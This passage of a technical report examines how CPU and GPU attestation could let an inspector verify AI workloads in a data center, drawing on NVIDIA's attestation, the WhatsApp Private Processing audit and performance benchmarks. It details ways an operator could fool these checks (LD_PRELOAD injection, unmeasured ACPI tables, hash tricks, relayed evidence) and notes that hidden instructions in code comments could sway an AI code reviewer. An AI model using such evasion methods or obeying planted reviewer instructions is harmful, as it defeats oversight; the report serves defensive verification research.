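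The other leaks were smaller. Across 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could infer something about a transfer's size from its timing. The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory, but the signal that reports completion is unprotected, so an attacker might forge it. Gu and colleagues did not settle on a security rating for CUDA's own traffic because the software is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it encrypt the remaining bookkeeping.

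Because the operator controls the server's memory, an inspector has more reason to worry about skipped and repeated commands than a cloud customer, who worries mostly about leaks. The experiments revealed the unprotected pointers but did not include an attack that changed an AI computation's result, so the practical danger is uncertain.

Newer processors and GPUs should eventually make staging buffers unnecessary by letting an approved GPU read private memory over an encrypted link. Linux gained initial support for this in February 2026. But according to Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers under version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

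### What the GPU's report leaves out

Schambach and colleagues explain that a successful check can establish that a GPU is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper chip in confidential-computing mode. The latest version of NVIDIA's reference page *GPU Claims* lists 31 statements that its checking software can return for each GPU. They include the hardware model, a unique device number, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether Secure Boot is on, whether debugging is off, whether the nonce matched, and whether the measurements agreed with the manifests. None of them identifies an AI model, dataset or program.

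The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings. It leaves out weights and compiled programs because they arrive as encrypted data through the copy engines, which decrypt any data encrypted with the right key. Suppose one server in the 10,000-GPU data center answers customer requests and another secretly trains a new model. If their GPUs have the same firmware and settings, their reports will differ only in details such as device numbers and nonces.

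The word "driver" in these results is also misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum called *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported modifying the NVIDIA driver's kernel module, loading it, and finding that the GPU still passed the check against the driver manifest. A reply explained that the manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

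This gap matters because the driver sets up the encrypted session and holds its keys. A malicious driver could leak the keys while the GPU still produced valid reports. The confidential virtual machine's measured boot therefore has to cover the driver, for example by including it in a disk image whose hash the boot process records.

| What an inspector wants to know | Processor's report | GPU's report |
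|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, for the Intel or AMD processor | Yes, for the NVIDIA GPU |
| Which firmware is running? | The virtual machine's firmware | The VBIOS and the firmware that the driver loads |
| Are the protections on? | Yes, including whether debugging is off | Yes, including whether debugging is off |
| Which kernel and NVIDIA driver are running? | Yes, if the boot process measures them | No |
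| Which inference program is running? | Yes, if the boot process or later software measures it | No |
| Which model weights did it load? | Only if a measured program hashes them and puts the hash in the report | No |

### One result from two chips

An inspector needs reports from both the processor and the GPU, since neither report covers the other chip. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential programs with Kubernetes, anchors trust in the processor. Each server puts its GPU evidence into a combined report, and one service checks it alongside the processor's measurements. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing on NVIDIA's newer chips, with an Intel TDX quote as the processor's report.

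Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can check a virtual machine and its GPUs together. Software on the server collects a TDX quote from the virtual machine and evidence from up to eight GPUs, and sends them to Intel in one request. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, which returns a signed result. Intel verifies NVIDIA's signature and issues a single signed token with separate sections for the Intel and NVIDIA findings. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Customers can also run the GPU check locally, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

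An inspector who accepted any token with a valid signature could approve a server that Intel considers out of date. In Intel's sample token, which has a lifetime of five minutes, the overall result for the GPUs is a pass, but the processor section gives the status of Intel's own firmware and security software as "OutOfDate" and lists six Intel security advisories. Intel lets customers write rules for accepting a result, and one of its examples requires a particular GPU model and driver version. An inspector would also have to write rules for the processor section.

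NVIDIA's half of this process runs on the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which compares GPU evidence with the reference values and returns a signed token that other software can check. The service runs in an attested enclave, a small protected area, so customers have some evidence about the software that checks their GPUs. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the service over a purely local check. According to the service's privacy notice, NVIDIA collects the IP address behind each request and the GPU's unique identity. An operator using the service therefore reveals some information to NVIDIA about how many GPUs it has, even if it wants to hide the number.

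NVIDIA's descriptions of what NRAS checks differ. In a blog post about Blackwell, NVIDIA says NRAS checks a bundle of the GPU's report and the processor's measurements. The service's own introduction mentions only evidence from GPUs and platforms, and in Intel's arrangement NVIDIA checks only the GPU part. An inspector using NRAS should confirm that the result includes the processor's measurements, because the GPU claims alone would not cover the program.

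The blog post also describes attestation as typically happening once, at startup, after which the customer sends secrets such as the keys to an encrypted model. That is enough for a customer who wants to know where a model is being sent, but an inspector checking a month-long declaration would want fresh reports throughout the month.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for combined attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is a draft submitted to the IETF, which has not adopted it as a standard. The format would have separate sections for the processor, the virtual machine's operating system and the GPUs, plus an overall status. The customer should release secrets only if every part passes. An optional field would record whether the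 parts are provably bound together, which bears on the separate question of whether the chips are in the same machine. The result would cover only the server's state when it collected the evidence, so the draft requires the platform to block later changes, such as plugging in another GPU, unless the whole server goes through attestation again.

### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

In April 2025, a security company tested how well the two halves fitted together in a commercial cloud. The results appear in CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The team used early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's combined check did not work there because of compatibility problems, so the team linked the two checks by hand:

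1. A client outside the cloud sent a nonce to a server program in the confidential virtual machine. The program returned a new certificate and a TDX quote that covered the nonce and the certificate's hash, and the client checked the quote.
2. The client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server was using the same certificate, so it was talking to the virtual machine that had produced the quote.
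3. The server program generated a second nonce and checked that the GPU was in confidential-computing mode, was not in a development mode, and was ready. It then obtained NVIDIA's token for the GPU and sent it to the client.
4. The client checked the token against its own rules and uploaded the work over the same connection.

Both halves behaved as expected. In step 3, however, the client relied on the server program to pick the GPU's nonce and to report the ready state, which the GPU's report does not include. A dishonest program could reuse an old nonce with an old GPU report. CENSUS wrote the program and could trust it, but an inspector would need to read its source code and confirm its hash, or at least supply the GPU's nonce.

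The team also tried to reproduce the reference values. It built its own Linux image and correctly predicted the value of one run-time register, but did not try to calculate another, which is harder to reproduce. It could check the hash of Google's virtual firmware with a Google tool, though Google had not published the source code. It rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave and got the same hash as Intel's version. At the time, Intel offered no way to do the same for the TDX module, so the team had to accept that hash as given.

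CENSUS reached the same conclusion about the NVIDIA driver as the forum thread. It also found that the virtual machine's kernel crashed when the team installed driver version 565 instead of version 550, which the deployment guide specified. An inspector who required every server to install the newest driver might therefore cause failures.

CENSUS warned that Intel's certificate service can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key. Intel could in principle re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considered this unlikely. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's attestation service and reported it to Intel. It recommends that clients compare the fields in every token with the original quote, because otherwise they are relying on Intel's online service instead of the evidence from the chip.

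## Tying the attested software to a particular model, dataset and job

The processor's and GPU's reports don't identify the model a server loads unless a program measured during boot hashes the weights and includes the hash in the data the processor signs. An inspector can then identify the program from the signed report and the model from the hash. Identifying the model this way is reliable only if the program correctly hashes the weights the server loads.

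### Hashing a model as it loads

Suppose the declared model's weights take up one terabyte. The loader, the part of the inference program that reads the weights, splits them into blocks of four megabytes, hashes each of the 250,000 blocks, and then hashes the list of block hashes. The final hash identifies the whole model. The list takes up only 12 megabytes, so every server can keep a copy and check each block as it arrives.

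If the loader hashes a file on disk and then reads it again to load it, the operator, who controls the disk, can supply the approved weights the first time and different ones the second. The loader should instead copy each block into the virtual machine's private memory, hash the copy, and send that same copy to the GPU.

Checking too early causes a similar problem. Gloria Z illustrates this with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model runs faster and uses less memory. If the loader hashes the original weights and an unmeasured program then converts them, the hash no longer describes the model that runs. If the loader hashes the converted weights, the hash won't match that of the original model the inspector tested. The inspector has to test the converted version or have the boot process measure the conversion program as well.

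A model's behavior depends on more than its weights, so the loader should also hash the file that describes the model's layers, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each request), the safety filter and the inference program's settings. Baker and colleagues describe an operator whose program swaps in a safer model whenever it recognizes a safety-related question. The hash of the declared weights could still be correct, and only examining the program would reveal the swap.

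On an Intel processor, the loader can extend a run-time register with each of these hashes. On an AMD processor, designers instead use the short value that software supplies for the report. Meta does this in Private Processing, a service that runs AI models on WhatsApp messages inside AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a program inside the virtual machine collects a proof for every model, prompt and software package it loads, and hashes the collection. The processor then signs a report that contains this hash and the hash of the machine's public key.

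An operator can treat a training dataset the same way. A record of a training job would hold the hashes of the starting weights, the training program, the dataset and the finished weights. Mithril Security, a French start-up, built AICert, an open-source tool that uses a TPM to link a model to the code and data that produced it. AICert does not check the code or data for anything harmful.

A dataset's hash doesn't show whether the dataset's description is accurate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that trusted hardware can guarantee that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. If a rule bans weapons data from training, the inspector still has to search the hashed dataset for it.

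### Releasing keys only after the report passes

A model's owner can require a machine to pass attestation before it can run the model. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key server. When a confidential virtual machine starts, it sends the key server an attestation report containing its public key. The server releases the decryption key only if the measurements in the report match the reference values, and it encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in its private memory.

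Gloria Z adds that the same rule should cover users' data. If a machine loads weights or accepts requests before anyone has checked its report, the secrets are already inside a machine that may be compromised.

Key release works well for a company that sends its model to someone else's data center. In the 10,000-GPU data center, however, the operator owns the model and has the unencrypted original, so it can ignore the key server and load the weights on an ordinary machine. The check constrains an operator only when someone else holds something the operator needs. WhatsApp users hold their messages, and their phones send them only to machines whose reports pass. An inspector could withhold test questions until a report passes. For a secret training run, the operator needs nothing from outsiders, because it already has the code, the data and the chips.

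### A workload certificate for one job

A workload certificate puts the hashes for one job into a single signed statement. If the inspector required one certificate per server per hour, the data center's 1,250 servers would produce 30,000 a day. The table shows an invented certificate for one server, with each hash cut to its first four characters.

| Field | Sample entry | How the inspector checks it |
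|---|---|---|
| Certificate number | Server 417, number 2,208 | Numbers 1 to 2,207 from this server must also exist |
| Job type | Inference | The program below must be an inference program |
| Chips | One processor and eight GPUs, by device number | All nine must be on the list of declared chips |
| Boot measurements | 7c1e | Compare with reference values for the firmware, kernel and disk image, including the NVIDIA driver |
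| Program and settings | a90b | Compare with the approved inference program and its approved configuration |
| Model weights | 3f52 | Compare with the hash of the model that passed its tests |
| System prompt and safety filter | d418 | Compare with the approved versions |
| Inputs | 52c7 | Ask for a sample of the stored requests and check that they fit the hash |
| Outputs | e06d | Ask for the matching answers and do the same |
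| Time | March 3, 2027, 09:00 to 10:00 UTC | Check where the program gets its time |
| Computing used | 8 GPU-hours | Compare with the number of GPUs and the time |
| Previous certificate | 18fa | Must equal the hash of certificate 2,207 |
| Signature | Signed with key 6be3 | The processor's report must contain the hash of this key |

The processor signs only its own report, which contains the boot measurements and the hash of the signing key. The measured program fills in the certificate's other fields and signs it with that key, whose private half stays inside the virtual machine. One report can therefore support many certificates, but a flaw in the program affects all of them.

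Some fields in the certificate are less reliable than others. The program can hash the weights itself, but it can't rely on the server's ordinary clock, which the operator controls. Meta instead uses a counter in AMD's processors that the hypervisor cannot influence, and sets it at startup from an authenticated time service. The operator can also easily inflate the GPU-hours. If a job needs 40 minutes and the certificate shows an hour, the GPUs are free for other work for 20 minutes. Rerunning a sample of declared jobs might expose the difference.

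Baker and colleagues propose a more ambitious certificate. The chips would start only system software that enforces the inspector's protocol beneath the operator's program. When loading a job, the operator would have to state in a fixed format whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The system software would then check this statement against the code and data it can access. During training, for example, GPUs repeatedly pool their results in an operation called all-reduce, which should involve the memory declared to hold the weights.

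The system software could run these tests itself, or it could sign a log of the job for the inspector to test later. The inspector could also run private tests in a sealed environment that releases only a few bits. The chip would keep a count of the certificates it had produced, so the operator couldn't delete one unnoticed.

This design doesn't require anyone to approve the operator's program in advance, but the operator can disguise a job. Baker and colleagues point out that a cluster might output a forbidden model encoded as harmless-looking data, or generate its training data internally so that none of it arrives from outside. They list verifying a job's code, model and data despite deliberate obfuscation as an open research problem. The certificate in the table needs less research, but the inspector must approve every program that can sign one.

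### What the WhatsApp audit found outside the measurement

If even one input that changes the program's behavior is left unhashed, an operator can use it to defeat such a certificate without breaking the hash function.

The best-documented examples come from Meta's Private Processing. Before the service launched, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review it, and six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. They had the source code and access to working machines, and assumed that the attacker was a Meta insider with physical access to the servers. An inspector's situation is similar, except that the inspector has to suspect the whole company. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 problems, eight of them rated high severity.

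One of the eight flaws involved environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. After the processor had taken its measurement, the virtual machine read some of these settings from a disk supplied by the host server. An insider could have put a malicious library on that disk and named it in LD_PRELOAD, a standard Linux variable that tells the system which library to load into a program before anything else. The library would then have replaced the main service with an altered copy, and the attestation report would still have passed. Meta now limits the characters that these settings can contain and rejects dangerous variables.

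An operator in the 10,000-GPU data center could use the same trick to make the function that hashes the weights return 3f52, the approved hash, for any model. The resulting certificate would be indistinguishable from one produced by hashing the approved model.

Another high-severity problem was in the ACPI tables, which describe a server's hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs that the kernel runs during startup. The host supplies these tables, and the processor did not measure them. The consultants wrote a table for a nonexistent device and confirmed that it could write a chosen value to a chosen address in a virtual machine's memory. An attacker could have used this to read messages or encryption keys. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta built a custom bootloader that checks the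 tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

The model files could also carry code, because Meta stored its weights in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. A reviewer who read all the source code but treated the weights as numbers would have missed any such instructions. Hess and colleagues recommended a format that cannot hold executable code, and Meta has fixed the problem.

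Meta left a fourth problem unresolved. To hash a folder of private files, its system hashed the contents of each file, put the results in order of file name, and hashed the sequence. It did not hash the names. Suppose an operator logs a folder with these two files:

- model.bin, containing the approved weights
- spare.bin, containing other weights that the program ignores

The operator then renames the first file ignored.bin and the second model.bin. Sorting the files alphabetically by name still puts their contents in the same order, so the folder's hash does not change, but the program now loads the other weights.

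Hess and colleagues rated this as low severity, and Meta answered that its private files can't make a virtual machine run unmeasured code. That answer is reasonable for a privacy service, where the danger is code that leaks messages. An inspector has more reason to worry, because switching the weights is itself a violation.

The audit also found errors in how users' phones checked the reports. The phones did not require a fresh nonce, so an attacker who broke into one machine and stole its keys could have replayed its report indefinitely. They also accepted the firmware version stated in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could have passed as up to date. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that the service at first had no checks on its NVIDIA GPUs.

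Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits concludes that the problems were implementation errors, not flaws in the basic idea of trusted execution environments, but expects other companies to repeat them. It also thinks Meta would have found many of them by testing how the system behaved when components misbehaved or sent malicious input. WhatsApp's service does a few narrow tasks, such as summarizing messages, so a data center that runs many kinds of jobs would probably have more unmeasured inputs.

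### Why a matching hash needs a known build and a public log

Even a complete measurement only identifies a file, but the inspector needs to know what the file does. Hess and colleagues describe how an insider could have exploited Meta's build process. The virtual machine's image contained programs that Meta had compiled internally, and an engineer had built the image's bootloader by hand and stored it on an internal server.

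In one scenario, a dishonest engineer changes the bootloader so that it compares only the first four bytes of a hash instead of all 32, and slips the change into a routine update. The company approves the new image and publishes its hash. Every ordinary test passes because the approved files still match. The engineer then makes a malicious startup file whose hash begins with the same four bytes. That takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, which is easy for a computer, whereas matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶, which is impossible in practice. The published hash is correct throughout, and users' phones accept the machine.

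Anyone who could rebuild the bootloader from its source code would notice that the hash was different. Meta has since introduced automatic builds that record which source code went into each image, but outsiders still can't reproduce the images. Hess and colleagues list this problem as only partly resolved. They also recommended that two engineers from separate teams approve each hash before publication.

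A public log addresses a different risk, that Meta could show reviewers one version of the software and run another on selected machines. Meta sends the hash of each new item to a log run by the internet company Cloudflare, which adds a timestamp and a signature. The phone rejects any machine whose software lacks a valid signature from the log. Hashes expire after weeks for the basic system image and after months for a model. Meta can withdraw an item sooner by adding it to a list that it publishes every three hours.

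Logging does not prevent malicious code from running. Hess and colleagues apply a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to be present as long as someone is likely to find it later. The prospect of discovery might deter a messaging company, but it might not deter an operator that needs only a few weeks of forbidden training. Discovery may also be delayed, because Meta may hold back an image for up to about 90 days when it contains a security fix that other companies have not yet announced.

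The log also needs a trustworthy keeper. Many public logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which each new summary depends on every earlier entry, so outsiders can detect a deleted or altered entry. Meta acknowledges that its log is instead a simple list kept by a third party, and Hess and colleagues noted that the system therefore depends on one central party being honest. If the inspector and the operator belong to rival states, each could keep a full copy of the log, and they could compare the copies.

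### Approving code that stays secret

Meta publishes hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps their contents private. It makes the service's binaries available to researchers. An AI developer may want to keep its code secret too, in which case the inspector needs a way to approve a program without reading it.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides obtain the reference value by simulating an approved startup inside a confidential-computing environment. The simulation would use the operator's secret code, and the environment would release only the measurements. The inspector could then use these to recognize the code on any server, but could not tell from them whether the code follows the rules.

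To check secret source code, the operator and the verifier could agree on a review program and run it in a sealed environment. The program would read the code, compile it, run tests, and release the hash of the compiled file with a verdict of "pass" or "fail". Each verdict is one bit, so even 1,000 such tests would release at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. A single bit can still be valuable to a competitor if it answers a question such as whether the training code uses a particular technique, so the operator would want to vet every test.

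A fixed set of tests catches only the tricks its designers thought of. Baker and colleagues give the example of a training program that, instead of training, overwrites the model's weights with values the operator computed elsewhere and hid in the dataset. This program would pass a test that compares the finished weights with the declared ones.

A language model running inside a trusted execution environment might do better. It could read unfamiliar code, follow what it does and return only a verdict, and the environment could then erase everything the model had read. Human inspectors remember what they have seen, which *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives as a reason to check by software.

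However, neither side can read a language model's weights and predict how it will judge a piece of code, whereas both can read a short test program and agree on what it does. An operator that knows which model will do the review can rewrite hostile code until its own copy of the model passes it, or hide instructions to the reviewer in the code's comments. A rival state may also suspect that the reviewer's developer trained it to overlook something. An AI reviewer could help an inspector decide which code needs closer attention, but its verdict is weak grounds for final approval.

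According to Harack, all the parties to the demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic could inspect the code, and only their data stayed private. The demonstration did not rely on an AI reviewer. A tester's questions need protection because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them.

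Attestable audits, a design by researchers at the University of Cambridge, apply a similar idea to safety benchmarks. Their prototype ran standard tests on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model inside a trusted execution environment and produced a result that others could verify. If a signed test result includes the hash of the model's weights, an inspector can look for the same hash in the workload certificates to confirm that the tested model is the one in service. Gloria Z cautions that researchers have so far tried such protocols with small models on ordinary processors and have yet to test them on the most advanced models.

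Harack thinks the demonstrated approach could work at scale today for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets against the United States or China. For those cases he proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee, where an operator would bring the data from its earlier computations. Hashes recorded when the computations ran would show whether the operator had brought the right data.

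These methods handle secret weights much more easily than secret code. Gloria Z explains that the weights and the user's request are numbers that a program multiplies and adds, so an inspector who understands the program may not need to see them. She is less sure that an inspector can judge a complicated inference system without seeing all of its code. For the inference-only data center, the simplest solution would be for the operator to run an open-source inference program and keep only the weights private, though this might be slower than using its own program. This would not work for research code, because the code is often what the developer most wants to hide.

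### Attested inference in commercial use

According to Gloria Z, the private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil are already in production. Apple and Google describe extending the protected area to the chips that run their models.

A user of Private Processing gets some of the evidence an inspector would want. The phone checks AMD's signature, the nonce, the firmware version and the log's signatures before it sends a message. The virtual machine checks its own GPU against NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if there is a mismatch, so the phone relies on the measured startup code for the GPU check. Each model has its own entry in the log, but the user learns only that the machine loaded some model that Meta had logged, because the contents stay private. An inspector with access to the model could identify it by computing its hash.

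In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari rates 20 ways to govern AI models in use on a four-point scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Ansari rates attested inference "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs roughly two or three years of integration, and attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions.

The rating is compatible with the four services already in operation because Ansari examined different companies. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 22, 2026. Google rents out confidential virtual machines and runs an attestation service, but it did not offer attested inference to developers using its models through Vertex AI. Amazon had the hardware features but did not offer them through Bedrock, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented any form of confidential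 inference. Consumer apps have therefore adopted the technology before the main commercial services for advanced models, which matter more to an inspector.

Ansari rated a certificate for every output, similar to the one in the table, as "requires R&D", or roughly five to ten years away. Academic researchers have designed such certificates, including a system called Laminator that binds an input, a model and an output together, but no vendor in the sample offers them. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning so that they can recognize it when a customer sends it back, but those signatures do not cover the whole computation.

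Ansari also judged whether each method would be adequate against 12 combinations of adversary and skill. Attested inference was adequate in two, partly adequate in six and inadequate in one, and the other three did not apply. Certificates for every output were not fully adequate in any. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a state-level organization that runs the model itself. These ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second rater scored seven of the 20 methods for readiness and agreed exactly on five.

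## From one server to a training cluster, and what it costs

The sample certificate covers one server with eight GPUs, which is enough when each server answers requests on its own. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months. At each step the GPUs process different examples, or different parts of the model, and combine their results through all-reduce, so every GPU's work affects the finished weights.

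This makes the links between GPUs as important to an inspector as the GPUs themselves. If an operator can alter the numbers in transit, or feed in results from an undeclared machine, 1,250 valid server reports do not show how the operator trained the model. Servers also break down. If each server in the 10,000-GPU data center failed once every three years on average, the operator would have to replace about one a day to keep the run going, and the first day's reports would soon no longer match the machines in use.

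### From one GPU to a rack

With each generation, NVIDIA has enlarged the group of GPUs it can protect together. Hopper's basic mode protects a single GPU. Its Protected PCIe mode assigns all the connected GPUs in a server to one customer. This mode isolates the GPUs as a group but does not encrypt NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). An operator who owns the server could therefore attach equipment to the links and read or alter the traffic.

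Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and can protect groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The NVSwitch chips that route the traffic see only encrypted data, so they are no longer part of the trusted computing base. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested these groups on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Two GPUs in a group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and separate groups ran side by side without access to each other. However, the physical server's software controls the switches, and the attestation evidence does not cover that software or its routing tables. Encryption should stop a doctored switch from reading or forging messages, but the inspector cannot learn from the attestation reports how the operator has connected the GPUs.

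Rubin, the newest generation, extends protection beyond a single server. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as one security domain that includes the connections between them. It announced the rack in January 2026, with partners due to offer it in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA now lists the rack as in full production. It claims "near-native" speed for the protected rack but gives no figures on its product page.

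| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One GPU, or all the connected GPUs in a server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | Eight GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Rubin | 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack | Inside the protected domain, according to NVIDIA |

Even with Rubin, 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 racks. In a June 2026 talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson discussed a confidential-computing system that spans several machines. They listed as an open problem how to bind separate chips into one trusted system so that nobody can relay or substitute evidence. In a relay attack, a server with a tampered GPU would answer the inspector with a report from a healthy GPU elsewhere.

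Some governance papers still say that GPU confidential computing does not support jobs on several GPUs. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), which rates 20 hardware mechanisms on the same four-point scale as the later study of deployed models, is one example. Ansari cites earlier work by Petrie and colleagues for this limit and concludes that the technology suits small checks better than full training runs. Within three months of that paper, several teams had published measurements from eight-GPU Blackwell servers.

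Ansari rated trusted execution environments as "requires R&D" for governance use, meaning the idea is plausible but lacks a working prototype. Besides the GPU limit, Ansari cited side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a chip's timing or power use, and a history of broken protections on Intel processors. Ansari rated chips that need a regularly renewed license to keep running as "near-term" if they build on commercial hardware, but "requires R&D" if they must withstand a state with physical access. Support for eight GPUs does not solve these other problems, and a frontier run still needs far more than eight.

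### How much speed an operator loses

The most controlled measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two researchers at the company Confidential.ai. They used one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each test with protection on and off, keeping the disks, model files and GPUs the same. They restarted the machine between runs because leftover activity from an earlier program could be mistaken for a slowdown caused by encryption. In one early test without this precaution, a job appeared to lose 16% of its speed when the true loss was 2%.

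With well-configured software, protection reduced inference throughput (the number of tokens produced per second) by less than 1% on one GPU. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its weights for each token, throughput fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight (median of five runs per setting). With standard software that lacked these adjustments, it fell by 30 to 40%.

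NVIDIA's own tests on a B300 server are broadly consistent with the lower figures. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA had helped adapt the software it tested, and the tests covered only inference.

Yin and Wang found larger losses on the B300 with vLLM, an open-source inference program. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, lost 13 to 14%, and mixture-of-experts models lost 25 to 28%. In another test that limited how fast requests arrived, the loss was only 1.1% because the GPU had spare capacity. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

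Earlier studies had found that the main slowdown occurs outside the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues tested language models on Hopper in 2024 and identified data transfers between the CPU and the GPU as an important source of delay. The GPU's arithmetic was barely slower. Yin and Wang got the same result on Blackwell, where a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed.

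### Why small requests suffer most

A processor controls a GPU by sending it commands called kernel launches, each of which starts one piece of work. On a B200, a launch takes 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command crosses an encrypted channel. In Confidential.ai's test of vLLM, each step of generating text needed about 185 launches. The extra 12 microseconds per launch added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds.

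The GPU needs about the same number of launches whether it serves eight users or 64. With more users, each step does more arithmetic and produces more tokens, so the fixed delay is a smaller share of the total. Longer prompts help for the same reason. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 on one B300 and found that protection cut throughput by 22% for prompts of 128 tokens and by 11% for 8,192 tokens.

Programmers can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of commands on the GPU and starting it with a single launch. In a synthetic test by Confidential.ai, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

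Reading the result of each step causes another delay. Normally the program requests a copy of the new token and prepares the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, it has to wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU sits idle. On one B200, this reduced throughput by 34 to 39% until the researchers moved the waiting to a separate thread so the main program could continue.

Protection also slows large transfers. Yin and Wang measured 55 gigabytes per second from the processor to a B300 without protection and 11 with it. The slowdown matters most when a program loads a model or repeatedly moves stored data back to the GPU. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one that opened several encrypted channels at once.

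### Training on eight GPUs

Researchers have measured training as well as inference, but none of the available tests used more than one server. On Confidential.ai's eight B200s, a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds to do work that took 13.95 seconds without protection, a 13% slowdown. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. Storing numbers in eight bits instead of 16, a common way to speed up training, raised the slowdown to 24%. The paper's headline range of 10 to 13% leaves out the eight-bit result.

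Verma and Drean, who work for the private AI service Tinfoil, measured fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. They ran each setting once and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps. Their losses were larger:

| Study | GPUs | Training job | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 8 B200 | 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | 12% |
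| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4, LoRA | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3, all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3, LoRA | 30% |

LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. It needs less arithmetic per step but nearly as much coordination, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step. A frontier training run does a lot of arithmetic per step, so its overhead should be closer to that in the rows without LoRA.

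The two teams disagree about what causes the training penalty. Confidential.ai's researchers attribute it entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Hopper does not encrypt NVLink and still lost 18%. Verma and Drean found that protection added 9 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between GPUs on both Hopper and Blackwell, and they suspect that setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware causes the delay. Blackwell has a further handicap because its switches, which can normally add up numbers for the GPUs during all-reduce, cannot do so with encrypted data.

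An older study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), suggested that protected training might be impractical. It reported that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. Combining the data into fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03. The study assumed that the GPUs encrypt and authenticate every message they exchange. It is apparently the earlier multi-GPU Hopper study that Verma and Drean say used emulated drivers. Its figures are a poor guide to Blackwell, which encrypts the links between GPUs at close to normal speed.

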